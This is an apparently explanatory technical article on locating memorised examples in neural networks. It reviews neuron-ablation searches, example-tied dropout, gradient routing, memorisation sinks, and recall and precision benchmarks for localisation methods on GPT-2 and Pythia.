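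Maini and colleagues ran the search on 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures in ResNet-9. On average, removing 5.1 neurons changed the answer for a mislabelled picture, compared with 15.7 for a clean one. More than 90 per cent of the mislabelled pictures needed fewer than ten. Accuracy on the rest of the training set was about 10 per cent higher on average after the removals for mislabelled pictures than after those for clean ones. The neurons were spread over several layers, in similar proportions for both kinds of picture. They concluded that memorisation is often confined to a few dispersed neurons, and then developed example-tied dropout, a training method that directs memorisation to neurons chosen in advance.

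The count has another possible explanation. When a frog is mislabelled "truck", the network still gives "frog" a high score because of what it has learned from other frogs. A correctly labelled frog has no comparably strong alternative. If "truck" scores only slightly higher than "frog", removing a few neurons will change the answer even if many others also contribute to it. Baldock and colleagues found that the top answer generally wins by a smaller margin on pictures with high prediction depths, which mislabelled pictures tend to have. Adding noise to the input protects against results that occur only at one exact point, but it does not make the margins equal. The search would be more convincing if it compared mislabelled and correctly labelled pictures on which the network was equally confident.

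Later experiments support the idea of a rival answer. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a four-layer transformer to add four-digit numbers, with 5 per cent of the training answers wrong in every digit. They translated each layer's output into a prediction for the first digit of the answer. For sums with memorised wrong answers, the next-to-last layer gave the correct digit about half the time and the memorised one about 10 per cent of the time. The last layer almost always gave the memorised digit, which shows that the network was still working out the right answer before replacing it.

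For example, the network had memorised 3536 + 4028 = 6108, when the true sum is 7564. Before memorisation, one neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Afterwards it kept roughly the same pattern, but its value for the memorised sum had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18. A localisation method could reasonably identify this neuron, but the neuron still mostly does ordinary arithmetic, with a small exception for the memorised sum.

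The later feed-forward layers had the most influence in this task, as the 2021 claim would predict. Memorisation also relied on earlier steps. In a second task, Du and colleagues asked questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" and planted some wrong answers. A model could memorise such an answer without working out who the mentor is. Yet when they erased the mentor's identity from the model's intermediate values, recall of the memorised answers fell substantially.

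In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) tested whether neurons divide into those that follow a rule and those that memorise exceptions. They trained two-layer networks to add numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113, with up to 80 per cent of the training answers wrong. They then ranked the neurons by how much each could affect the output. They took the set from the top of the ranking that gave the best accuracy on unseen sums, and the smallest set from the bottom that could still reproduce the wrong answers. In wide enough networks, the two sets did not overlap.

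Keeping only the rule-following neurons improved accuracy on new sums much less than filtering the weights within every neuron. In networks that learn this kind of addition, each neuron's weights tend to rise and fall in a regular wave. Liu and Lu kept the strongest wave in each neuron and discarded the rest. Even with 80 per cent of the training answers wrong, the filtered network got almost every new sum right, while the discarded parts could still reproduce many of the wrong answers. The rule and the exceptions were therefore mixed within the same neurons, so no list of neurons could have separated them fully.

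The filter works only because mathematicians know what a solution to this task looks like. Merullo and colleagues offer a more general alternative to choosing neurons, which is to split the weights into components by how sharply the model's error rises when those components change. Memorised examples are associated with sharper rises, and the split separated memorised from general behaviour in both language models and vision transformers.

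### What a detection score measures

Maini and colleagues suggest that an example is probably mislabelled if the greedy search can change the network's answer by removing only a few neurons. On CIFAR-10 with 10 per cent wrong labels, this test had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.89, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen mislabelled picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

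The AUC depends only on how many neurons the search removed, so it is not evidence that the search found the right ones. Suppose the search removes 5 neurons for a mislabelled frog and 16 for a clean one. Replacing them with 5 and 16 randomly chosen neurons would leave the AUC unchanged, even though the locations would then be meaningless.

Methods that don't identify a location detect mislabelled pictures about as well. Ranking pictures by how late in training the network learns them had an AUC of 0.87. Ranking them by how quickly the network forgets them when training continues without them had an AUC of 0.93, better than the neuron search. Detection can show that a method responds to memorisation, but testing whether it identifies the right locations requires a location control or at least an ablation test.

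### Twelve language tasks

The 2021 claim came from experiments on image models, and language models might behave differently. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, tested it on 12 text-classification tasks, including sentiment, hate speech, topic and whether one sentence follows from another. In each task they gave 15 per cent of the training examples a randomly chosen wrong label. They then fine-tuned four 12-layer language models (BERT, OPT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) for 50 epochs.

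Dankers and Titov applied four techniques to these models. Layer retraining follows the earlier method, except that it resets layers to their weights from before fine-tuning instead of random ones. Layer swapping replaces layers with the corresponding ones from a model fine-tuned on the original labels. In both cases, they replaced every possible run of consecutive layers, from one to all 12, and counted how many wrong labels the model no longer gave. Forgetting gradients measure how much each layer would have to change for the model to unlearn the wrong labels. Probing trains a small separate classifier to predict from a layer's neuron values whether an example has a wrong label, and credits each layer with any improvement over the previous layer.

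Before using the techniques, the researchers tested whether they could find layers known to have been trained on altered labels. They fine-tuned the whole model on one task with correct labels, but only two layers (1 and 2, 6 and 7, or 11 and 12) on a second task with altered labels. A technique was counted as correct if it gave its highest score to one of those two layers. A random guess would be correct 2 times in 12, or 17 per cent of the time.

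| Technique | What a high score for a layer means | How often the top layer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Layer retraining | The model loses wrong labels when the layer is relearned from clean data | Nearly always |
| Layer swapping | The model loses wrong labels when it gets the layer from a clean model | Nearly always |
| Forgetting gradients | Unlearning the wrong labels would change the layer a lot | Just over 60% |
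| Probing | Wrong labels become easier to recognise at this layer | Just over 60% |

For Pythia, the gradients did barely better than guessing. Dankers and Titov had adjusted the gradient scores on two other tasks to make them more accurate, but this did not help with Pythia.

In the main experiment, where every layer could change, replacing any single layer usually made the model lose fewer than 15 per cent of the wrong labels. For two tasks examined closely in OPT, undoing the memorisation completely meant replacing 7 to 10 layers. Early layers generally mattered more than late ones, the reverse of the 2021 claim. In a larger, 24-layer version of OPT, the middle layers mattered most.

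The pattern also depended on the task. To compare tasks, Dankers and Titov computed a centre of gravity, $\sum_{i=1}^{12} \alpha_i \, i$, where $\alpha_i$ is layer $i$'s share of the total score. If all layers matter equally, the result is 6.5. The centre was lowest for tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and higher for topic classification. The order of the tasks was much the same across the four models. Memorisation tended to involve later layers in tasks where the model did better on new examples, so the idea that generalisation comes first is partly true, at least for those tasks.

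To see why early layers mattered, they drew a line between the average neuron values of two classes and measured where the mislabelled examples fell along it at each layer. The examples moved gradually from their original class towards the assigned one. Swapping the bottom six layers of OPT stopped this movement in every task. Swapping the top six did so in only a few, because in some tasks the examples had already moved closer to the assigned class before those layers. This also helps to explain the high prediction depths in image classifiers, since a label can become readable late even though the layers that produce it start working much earlier.

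These results describe the mislabelled examples as a group. A gradual pattern could also arise if the model stored each example in a single layer, with different examples in different layers. If the examples were spread evenly over 12 layers, replacing one layer would erase about 8 per cent of them, which fits the finding of fewer than 15 per cent. The results for longer runs of layers fit less well, since replacing seven layers would erase only 58 per cent. Dankers and Titov acknowledge that they did not examine examples individually, so it remains open whether each one is stored in a single layer.

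### When techniques disagree

Dankers and Titov applied all four techniques to the same models with the same wrong labels, and the results only partly agreed. Retraining and swapping produced very similar layer rankings, and the gradient results were broadly consistent with them. Probing gave more weight to deeper layers, and its layer scores correlated only weakly with those from the other techniques.

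Two separate studies may disagree because their networks, data or training differ, but here only the technique differed. A statement such as "layer 9 matters most for memorisation" is therefore incomplete unless it names the technique.

The wrong labels control only what the network memorises, so they cannot settle which technique locates it correctly. The techniques may both be right, because they measure different things. If layer 3 stores a label and layer 9 makes it easier to read, retraining may point to layer 3 and probing to layer 9. An engineer who wants to remove the label needs the layer that stores it, so the probing result would mislead them.

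Agreement between techniques does not prove a result either. Retraining and swapping both replace whole layers and count the lost labels, so they probably share the same errors. Agreement between swapping and the gradients should be stronger evidence because the two methods work differently, but the gradients often indicated the wrong layer when the answer was known. Findings supported by all four techniques, such as the absence of a single responsible layer, are more reliable than the scores of individual layers.

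The location control is better evidence than agreement, but it favours retraining and swapping. Both techniques replace whole layers, and Dankers and Titov confined the wrong labels to whole layers, so the techniques' near-perfect results may partly reflect that match. A harder test would confine a memorised example to weights scattered across many layers.

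## Confining a memorised example to weights chosen in advance

Chang and colleagues had already built a location control of this harder kind in 2023, in the experiment with 156 definition sentences. They trained a randomly chosen 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent of the feed-forward columns, scattered over every layer. In the smallest GPT-2 model, 0.1 per cent is only 37 columns in the whole network.

### Training a sentence into random columns

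Chang and colleagues train the chosen columns on each sentence until the loss falls below 0.05. For a sentence of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token after seeing all the earlier ones. A loss of 0.05 means that this probability is typically about 95 per cent. Suppose 30 tokens follow the first one. Their individual losses add up to less than 1.5. A token that is not the model's top choice has a probability of at most one half, and so a loss of at least 0.69. At most two of the 30 predictions can therefore be wrong, which is why Chang and colleagues can prompt the model with nothing but the sentence's first token.

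Because all the other weights stay frozen, the trained model differs from the original only in the chosen columns. Training turns each chosen column $v_i$ into $v_i + \delta_i$, so setting every $\delta_i$ to zero is guaranteed to recover the original model, which was not trained on the sentence. That guarantee applies only to the changes, not to the whole columns. Ablation sets the entire column to zero. This also removes $v_i$, which already contributed to the model's handling of other text before this training. If ablating the correct columns harms performance on other text, the loss of $v_i$ may be the reason. Restoring the original columns would remove the sentence more cleanly.

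Some of the trained columns may contribute nothing, because they are drawn at random, regardless of which neurons respond to the sentence. Column $i$ adds $h_i(v_i + \delta_i)$ to the feed-forward block's output, and the weights that determine when neuron $i$ fires are frozen. If the neuron's activation stays near zero throughout the sentence, its column can hardly affect the output, however far training moves it.

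Chang and colleagues partly address the problem of unused columns by training a smaller share of them, since a model with fewer columns to train is less likely to memorise the sentence without using them all. Every localisation method found a larger proportion of the chosen columns at 0.1 per cent than at 1 per cent. That fits their explanation, but fewer columns probably also have to change more, which would make them easier to find even if a few were idle. A direct check would be to restore the columns a few at a time and see whether the model still recites the sentence. The scores seem not to depend on the particular columns drawn. In the smallest GPT-2 model, they barely changed when Chang and colleagues drew different columns or enlarged the set to 328 sentences.

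### Tying neurons to pictures

Injection adds one sentence to a finished model. With example-tied dropout, also from 2023, Maini and colleagues reserved neurons before training so that a single network could memorise thousands of wrong labels in a known location.

Ordinary dropout switches off a fresh random set of neurons at each training step. Example-tied dropout uses fixed sets instead. In every layer, a share $p_{\text{gen}}$ of the neurons is always on. Each training picture also has its own small set, of size $p_{\text{mem}}$, from the remaining neurons, and these are on only when the network trains on that picture. If $g$ is a list of ones and zeros marking the neurons that are always on, and $m^{(i)}$ marks the set belonging to picture $i$, the layer passes on

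$$\tilde{z} = z \odot (g + m^{(i)}) \ \text{ in training}, \qquad \tilde{z} = z \odot g \ \text{ afterwards}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. In a layer of ten channels, for example, channels 1 to 4 might always be on, while a frog labelled "truck" also has channels 5 and 8. After training, the experimenter switches off channels 5 to 10 for every picture.

Maini and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 this way with 10 per cent of the labels wrong. The table gives the percentage of labels the network matched before and after they dropped the reserved neurons.

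| Dataset | Wrong labels | Clean training pictures | New pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3 → 3.1 | 99.9 → 90.8 | 79.3 → 82.7 |
| MNIST | 100 → 0.1 | 100 → 99.2 | 99.0 → 99.3 |
| SVHN | 99.6 → 1.4 | 99.9 → 95.8 | 89.5 → 89.6 |

Ordinary mistakes account for some of the remaining matches. After the removal, the CIFAR-10 network misclassified 17.3 per cent of new pictures. The same error rate, spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, would match 1.9 per cent of the wrong labels by chance. The same calculation gives 0.1 per cent for MNIST and 1.2 per cent for SVHN. The measured figures are only slightly higher, so the neurons that stayed on kept very little of the memorised labels.

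Most of the clean CIFAR-10 pictures that the network no longer classified correctly were themselves mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, so it had probably memorised them too. Accuracy on new pictures rose, which also suggests that the network kept its general ability.

Maini and colleagues trained one comparison network with ordinary dropout and another with only 40 per cent of its weights. Both still matched more than 99 per cent of the wrong labels, so a shortage of neurons does not explain the result. Enlarging the always-on group by raising $p_{\text{gen}}$ from 0.1 to 0.6, with $p_{\text{mem}}$ at 0.2, increased the final accuracy on clean pictures from 86.9 to 95.0 per cent, but it also increased the share of wrong labels still matched from 2.8 to 6.9 per cent. Apparently, more memorisation occurs in the shared part of the network when that part is larger.

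The method works better as a location control for memorised examples as a group than for any single example. Maini and colleagues dropped all the reserved neurons together, so their results do not show that the frog's label was stored in the frog's own set of neurons. The sets also overlap. If each picture's set is a random third of the reserved neurons, and there are 50,000 training pictures, each reserved neuron is on for nearly 17,000 of them. A localisation method that picks out a neuron outside the frog's set could be wrong, or it could have found a neuron that training on other pictures made useful for labelling the frog.

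### Masking the gradients

Example-tied dropout lets the always-on neurons learn from every picture, including the mislabelled ones. A stricter approach is to stop the memorised examples from changing any weights outside the reserved part. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by masking gradients. In the usual form, they replace a layer's output $z$ with

$$z' = m \odot z + (1-m) \odot \text{sg}(z)$$

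Here $m$ is a mask of ones and zeros that depends on the training example, and $\text{sg}(z)$ has the same value as $z$ but blocks the gradient. The two parts add up to $z$, so the mask doesn't change the network's output. It affects only learning, because the gradient can flow back through a neuron only where the mask is 1.

In a small demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraw them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the second half, and added a penalty that kept the numbers small. A separate network that received only the second half could redraw 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4.

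The separation was much less clean in a language model with 0.7 billion weights. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Ablating these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on a collection of hazardous biology texts, but by 1.94 on general web text. An increase of 1.94 makes the correct next token about a seventh as likely on average. They then trained the ablated model for 32 steps on general text and briefly on two of the biology texts. This left the loss 0.03 above its level before ablation on general text and 0.18 above it on the biology texts. The reserved neurons therefore held something specific to biology, but the model also used them for general text.

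A memorised passage is a much narrower target than the topics in those experiments. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) tested gradient masking on individual stories. The researchers trained a model with 344 million weights on 20,000 short children's stories that appeared once each and 100 that appeared 128 times each. In each feed-forward block, the repeated stories could change only the weights of the reserved neurons, and the other stories could change only the remaining weights.

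Even with all its neurons switched on, the model predicted new stories considerably worse than an ordinary model did. The repeated stories made up nearly two fifths of what it was trained on, and most of its feed-forward neurons could not learn from them. Removing the reserved neurons made the predictions worse still, and the damage grew as training went on. This second result is more surprising, because the other stories had never changed those neurons' weights.

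### Why other neurons come to depend on the reserved ones

Masking controls which weights learn from an example, but every neuron still takes part in the prediction. When the model trains on an ordinary story, the reserved neurons contribute to its output, and the other neurons learn to supply the rest.

Suppose the right output for every ordinary example is 10, and memorising one story has left a reserved neuron that always adds 2. The general neurons can then learn to give 8, which makes the total right. Removing the reserved neuron lowers the output to 8, although a model that had never seen the story would have learned to give 10. The researchers call this co-adaptation.

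The dependence builds up gradually. If each training step corrects a tenth of the remaining error, the shortfall caused by the reserved neuron is 0.2 after one step, about 1.3 after ten, and almost 2 after 50. It then stays there, because the general neurons have fully adjusted.

*Memorization Sinks* proves a version of this for a simplified network with two layers, no non-linear function between them, and a fixed first layer. The network sees the memorised example once and then takes $N$ training steps on other examples. Let $f_d$ be this network after the removal of its reserved neurons, and $\hat{f}$ a network that never saw the memorised example but otherwise had the same training. For an input $x$, the theorem states that

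$$\lVert f_d(x) - \hat{f}(x) \rVert \ge N\gamma(1-\gamma)^N c^2 \lVert x \rVert$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size and $c$ is the smallest similarity between any two training inputs. The theorem requires $c$ to be greater than zero, so every pair of inputs must have something in common. That makes sense, because a reserved neuron that stayed silent on all other inputs would give the general neurons nothing to adjust to.

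The researchers conclude that co-adaptation increases with further training. The bound supports this only for about the first $1/\gamma$ steps, after which it stops rising and falls towards zero. The real difference need not shrink when its lower bound falls, and in the example above it levels off. The language model provides better evidence that dependence grows.

Co-adaptation makes the ground truth harder to define. As with injection, the network may recall an example using more than the weights that trained on it, because the reserved neurons receive their inputs from the general ones. But here the general neurons may also depend on the reserved ones for unrelated text, so ablating exactly the right neurons can still harm the whole model. Injection partly avoids this problem because the other weights are frozen and cannot adjust to the new sentence, though they may already depend on what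 the chosen columns did before.

As one remedy, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, switch off the reserved weights for some of the ordinary training text, so that the other weights have to predict it alone. For text on the target topic, the network uses all its weights to make the prediction, but training changes only the reserved ones. This method masks the gradients of the weights themselves. The original form of gradient routing masks the gradients of neurons, which does not stop training from changing the column of weights through which a masked neuron affects the output.

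They tested this with English and Spanish versions of the children's stories, in a model with 64 million weights. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward neurons for Spanish. They left some Spanish stories unlabelled, so that training on these could change any weight, and measured how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the network. With 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, the model after ablation predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7 per cent. Most of the change from unlabelled Spanish still went to the reserved weights, presumably because they already handled Spanish.

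Leakage was lower in larger models, over a range from 8 to 64 million weights. In a separate test with biology articles from Wikipedia, the method needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general performance. These results are encouraging for topics and languages, but they may not carry over to single passages, because a memorised English story looks much like any other English story and lacks the distinct vocabulary and grammar that set Spanish stories apart.

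### Memorisation sinks

*Memorization Sinks* proposes a solution closer to example-tied dropout. Each training passage has an identifier, which a fixed rule uses to select a set of reserved neurons, called sink neurons. Whenever the passage appears, those sink neurons are on and the others are off. The shared neurons are always on and learn from every passage, so the model can still pick up general skills from repeated text. Because most sink neurons are off for any given passage, the shared neurons cannot rely on them.

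The shared neurons can also memorise in this design, but the argument is that they retain less. Each time the model trains on a repeated story, it learns a little of the exact wording, and training on other stories then partly overwrites it. A sink neuron is active for only a fraction $p$ of those other stories, so it loses less of the wording.

As a rough illustration, suppose the model trains on one story 100 times among 3,900 others. Each exposure to that story adds 1 unit of memory to both the shared neurons and the sinks, and each other story removes 0.02 units from the neurons that are on. The shared neurons end up with $100 - 78 = 22$ units. If $p$ is 0.3, the sinks end up with $100 - 23.4 \approx 77$ units. The paper's theoretical analysis has the same form. It also predicts that the advantage disappears if the sinks are on too often, and in the experiments isolation broke down when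 $p$ was 0.7.

In the experiment with 100 repeated stories, 70 per cent of the feed-forward neurons were shared and the rest were sinks, with 30 per cent of the sinks on for each story. An ordinary model had a loss close to zero on the repeated stories. With its sinks removed, the new model had a loss on them about two thirds that of a model that had not memorised them, and it predicted new stories about as well as the ordinary model. In smaller models, removing the sinks harmed general performance more.

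The researchers then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on 1 and 2 billion tokens. Most of the data was web text, and the repeated material was 5,000 children's stories. Ordinary training left a wide gap between the loss on these stories and the loss on new ones. Removing the sinks closed at least half of this gap. The models also predicted new stories at least about as well as models that had seen each story only once.

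Closing half the gap is useful for reducing memorisation, but it is a weak location control. Up to half of the measured advantage on the repeated stories remained in the shared part of the network, so a localisation method that identified shared neurons could be partly right. The researchers also measured loss rather than recitation and, as in the example-tied dropout experiments, removed all the reserved neurons at once. Testing the location of a single story would mean removing only that story's sinks, then checking that the model forgets it and still remembers the other 99.

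The method also depends on recognising repeated text. To test this, the researchers gave a repeated story a random new identifier on some of its appearances. Isolation still worked when 10 per cent of appearances (about 13 of 128) were changed in this way, but was much weaker at 50 per cent. For the larger models, they computed each document's identifier by hashing its tokens, so identical documents got the same identifier. A copy with even one changed word will almost always get a different identifier and so a different set of sinks. On the web, the same passage appears with different headers, typing errors and surrounding text, so a single memorised passage could be spread over many sets.

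## Measuring how many of the chosen weights a method finds

Injection gives every planted sentence its own known list of columns, so researchers can check a method's answer neuron by neuron. Chang and colleagues did this in 2023 with five localisation methods and four language models, two GPT-2 and two Pythia. Three of the methods, Zero-Out, Activations and Integrated Gradients, score neurons individually. Slimming and Hard Concrete learn a mask for all the neurons at once, with values that set how much each neuron is turned down.

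### Scoring neurons singly

Zero-Out applies ablation to each neuron in turn. If $\ell(x)$ is the loss on sentence $x$, and $\ell_{-i}(x)$ is the loss with neuron $i$ set to zero, the neuron's score is

$$A_i = \ell_{-i}(x) - \ell(x)$$

A neuron whose removal raises the loss from 0.04 to 0.30 scores 0.26. Zero-Out needs a separate run of the model for every neuron. On the largest Pythia model, each sequence takes eight and a half hours, so 156 sentences would take about 55 days on one graphics card. Chang and colleagues have no Zero-Out results for that model.

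Zero-Out can also miss neurons whose effects are redundant. Suppose two neurons each add 1 in favour of the right word, and a total of 1 is enough for a confident prediction. Removing either neuron alone leaves the prediction unchanged, so both score zero, even though removing both would destroy it.

Activations measures how much each neuron adds to the output of its block. If the model has to predict $n$ tokens, and $h_{i,t}$ is the neuron's value when it predicts token $t$,

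$$A_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |h_{i,t}| \, \lVert v_i \rVert$$

This takes a single run of the model. The formula contains no loss, so the score does not depend on whether the model predicts the sentence correctly. A neuron that lowers the probability of the right word can score as high as one that raises it.

Integrated Gradients does use the prediction. It turns a layer's neurons up gradually from zero to their actual values and adds up how much each one raises the probability of the correct token along the way. For one token, with $h$ as the layer's list of neuron values and $P(\alpha h)$ as the probability when all of them are scaled by $\alpha$, neuron $i$ gets

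$$\text{IG}_i = h_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha h)}{\partial h_i} \, d\alpha$$

and its final score is the average over the tokens. The gradual path matters because a gradient measured only at the end can be misleading. In the example of the two neurons, suppose the probability climbs from 0 to 0.9 as their total goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At the actual total of 2 the gradient is zero. Along the path, however, the probability rises during the first half, and each neuron gets a score of 0.45. Integrated Gradients therefore credits both neurons where Zero-Out credits neither.

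A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a few points. Chang and colleagues used 20 points after finding that using up to 300 brought no improvement. Even with 20, one sequence took about 43 minutes on the largest Pythia model.

### Learning a mask over many neurons

Slimming gives each neuron a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1 and changes the block's output from $\sum_i h_i v_i$ to $\sum_i m_i h_i v_i$. All the numbers start at 1, which leaves the model as it was. The model's own weights stay frozen while training adjusts the mask to minimise

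$$\ell_m(x) + \lambda \sum_i |m_i|$$

where $\ell_m(x)$ is the loss with the mask in place. The second term charges a price $\lambda$ for keeping a neuron on. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, switching off a neuron pays when it raises the loss by 0.002 but not when it raises it by 0.05. The final $m_i$ is the neuron's score.

The price depends on how far each neuron is turned up, so training may also turn a useful neuron down from 1 to 0.6 if the model can manage with a weaker signal. Hard Concrete charges for whether a neuron is on at all. That kind of charge jumps from nothing to full price, which gives training no slope to follow, so the method makes the switches random and trains their odds. At each training step it draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for each neuron and computes

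$$\hat{m}_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{u_i}{1-u_i} + \log m_i\right)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, $m_i$ is now any positive number, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the results gather near 0 and 1. The method then stretches $\hat{m}_i$ to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and cuts off whatever falls below 0 or above 1. Many switches thus end up exactly off or exactly on. With $m_i = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, a switch is fully off 23 per cent of the time, fully on 23 per cent of the time and somewhere between for the rest.

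The penalty is the sum of each neuron's probability of being at least partly on. After training, neuron $i$'s score is $\sigma(\log m_i)$, which equals $m_i/(1+m_i)$, so a neuron with $m_i = 9$ scores 0.9.

Both mask methods are fast. On the largest Pythia model, Slimming took about 12 seconds per sequence and Hard Concrete about a minute. They can also detect that two neurons can substitute for each other, because switching off both raises the loss. But a sparse mask is trained to select a set of neurons that is sufficient to reproduce the sentence. If either of two neurons is enough, Hard Concrete's penalty favours keeping one and dropping the other, even if the experimenter trained both. Slimming may instead leave both half on, since its penalty is the same either way.

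### Recall, precision and chance

Let $G$ be the set of injected neurons and $\hat{G}$ the set that a method names. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|G \cap \hat{G}|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|G \cap \hat{G}|}{|\hat{G}|}$$

Recall is the share of the injected neurons that the method finds, and precision is the share of its selected neurons that were injected. Chang and colleagues report recall at $k$, where the method selects $k$ per cent of all neurons.

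Recall or precision alone can be perfect even when the answer is wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of pets. The descriptions "animal" and "dog" are both wrong, but "animal" has perfect recall because it covers every pet, and "dog" has perfect precision because every dog is a pet. Similarly, a localisation method that named every neuron in the network would have a recall of 100 per cent.

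Fixing $k$ prevents that trick, since every method has to name the same number of neurons. It also ties precision to recall. Suppose the network has $N$ neurons and the experimenter injected a share $r$ of them. There are $rN$ injected neurons, of which the method finds $\text{recall} \times rN$, and it names $kN$ neurons in all. Dividing the number found by the number named gives

$$\text{precision} = \text{recall} \times \frac{r}{k}$$

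For a given $r$ and $k$, the two measures always rank the methods in the same order, but when $k$ is larger than $r$ they give quite different impressions of how good the methods are.

As a baseline, a random choice of $k$ per cent of the neurons will on average contain $k$ per cent of the injected ones, so its average recall is $k$ and its average precision is $r$. Dividing a method's recall by $k$ shows how many times better than chance it did.

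In GPT2-XL, an injection of 0.1 per cent alters the columns of about 307 of the 307,200 feed-forward neurons. When Hard Concrete selects 0.1 per cent of the neurons, its recall is 47.5 per cent, which means it finds about 146 of the 307. Its precision is also 47.5 per cent, because it selects the same number of neurons as were injected. Selecting 307 neurons at random would find an average of one injected neuron in roughly every three attempts.

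When Hard Concrete selects 0.5 per cent of the neurons, recall rises to 68.0 per cent, but the method selects 1,536 neurons to find about 209 injected ones, a precision of 13.6 per cent. The 1,229 extra neurons include only 63 more injected ones, or about one in 20. Switching off all the selected neurons to erase the sentence would therefore also switch off more than 1,300 that nobody had trained on it.

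Studies of circuits, the parts and connections that carry out a task in a network, often use a measure that does not depend on $k$. *InterpBench* (2024) supplies small transformers whose circuits are known by construction and compares methods by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen member of the circuit above a randomly chosen non-member. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) does the same with a model trained to contain a known circuit.

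AUROC takes account of false positives over the whole ranking, but it can be misleadingly high when few neurons are correct answers. Suppose a method ranked 1 per cent of GPT2-XL's other neurons above all 307 injected ones, and the other 99 per cent below. Its AUROC would be 0.99, but the first 3,070 or so neurons on its list would be wrong, so the top 1,536 would include no injected ones. Recall and precision at a small $k$ are more informative for someone who intends to ablate the top-ranked neurons.

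### Cutting per layer or across the network

A method can select 0.1 per cent of the neurons by taking the top 0.1 per cent of each layer, or by ranking all the neurons together and taking the top 0.1 per cent overall. Chang and colleagues selected neurons by layer for their main results and tried ranking across the whole network as a check.

The network-wide cut generally gave lower recall than the per-layer cut, although it seems the more natural choice because the injected columns came from the whole network, with no quota for each layer. All five methods tend to give their highest scores to neurons in the bottom layers, so a network-wide list includes hardly any from the upper layers. For Integrated Gradients on the smallest GPT-2 model, recall at 0.1 per cent was about 54 per cent with the per-layer cut and 36 per cent with the network-wide one.

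The per-layer cut also limits recall, however good a method's scores are. In GPT2-XL, 307 columns drawn at random average 6.4 per layer, but one layer may have three and another ten. A method that selects six neurons in each layer must make three mistakes in the first and miss four injected neurons in the second. Over the whole network, even a perfect ranking would have a recall of only about 81 per cent at $k = 0.1$ per cent. At 0.2 per cent the limit is over 99 per cent, because the quota is then large enough for nearly every layer.

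This may explain some exceptions to the general pattern. On GPT2-XL, Hard Concrete found slightly more of the chosen weights with the network-wide cut at $k = 0.1$ per cent (49.8 per cent, against 47.5), but fewer at 0.5 per cent (63.6, against 68.0). On the smallest model, Slimming had higher recall with the network-wide cut (62.7 per cent, against about 60).

A per-layer quota also suits this benchmark better than it may suit ordinary memorised data, because the injected columns are spread roughly evenly over the layers. If a passage that the model memorised in ordinary training depended on only 10 of the 48 layers, a method with a fixed quota per layer would make almost four fifths of its selections in layers with no relevant weights.

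### Results for the four models

With the per-layer cut, every method found far more injected neurons than a random choice, and the two mask methods did best in every setting. Hard Concrete's recall was above 80 per cent on every model except GPT2-XL when 0.1 per cent of the columns were injected and the method selected 0.5 per cent.

The table gives results for the network-wide cut, also with 0.1 per cent of the columns injected. The first number in each pair is recall when the method selects 0.1 per cent of the neurons, and the second is recall when it selects 0.5 per cent. A random choice would score 0.1 and 0.5 per cent on every model.

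| Method | GPT-2 (124M weights) | GPT2-XL (1.5B) | Pythia (2.8B) | Pythia (6.9B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 51.2 / 96.4 | 49.8 / 63.6 | 45.6 / 85.9 | 28.7 / 55.8 |
| Slimming | 62.7 / 95.4 | 18.1 / 54.0 | 45.0 / 73.6 | 39.1 / 64.3 |
| Zero-Out | 57.4 / 91.9 | 14.7 / 31.1 | 16.4 / 25.8 | not run |
| Integrated Gradients | 36.0 / 75.5 | 2.5 / 6.0 | 12.6 / 21.9 | 19.7 / 28.9 |
| Activations | 9.0 / 23.4 | 3.5 / 6.7 | 8.0 / 40.5 | 21.2 / 50.2 |

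The share of chosen weights a method finds depends as much on the model as on the method. Integrated Gradients found three quarters of the injected neurons in the smallest model and 6 per cent in GPT2-XL. It did better on both Pythia models than on GPT2-XL, even though they are larger, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

All five methods beat chance, and in that sense Chang and colleagues are right to conclude that all five can localise, but beating chance is a very weak test here. On GPT2-XL, Activations had a recall of 6.7 per cent when it selected 0.5 per cent of the neurons. This is 13 times better than chance, but only 21 of the 1,536 neurons it selected were correct.

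With 1 per cent of the columns injected, the weaker methods sometimes performed close to chance. In GPT2-XL, that is 3,072 injected neurons. Integrated Gradients selected 3,072 neurons with the network-wide cut, and about 43 of these were injected neurons, compared with about 31 expected from a random choice. Hard Concrete found about 670.

Whether recall is higher with fewer injected columns also depends on the cut. With the per-layer cut, it was higher for every method. With the network-wide cut, Hard Concrete's recall on the largest Pythia model fell from 69.4 per cent when 1 per cent of the columns were injected to 55.8 per cent when 0.1 per cent were. In both cases, the method selected five times as many neurons as there were to find.

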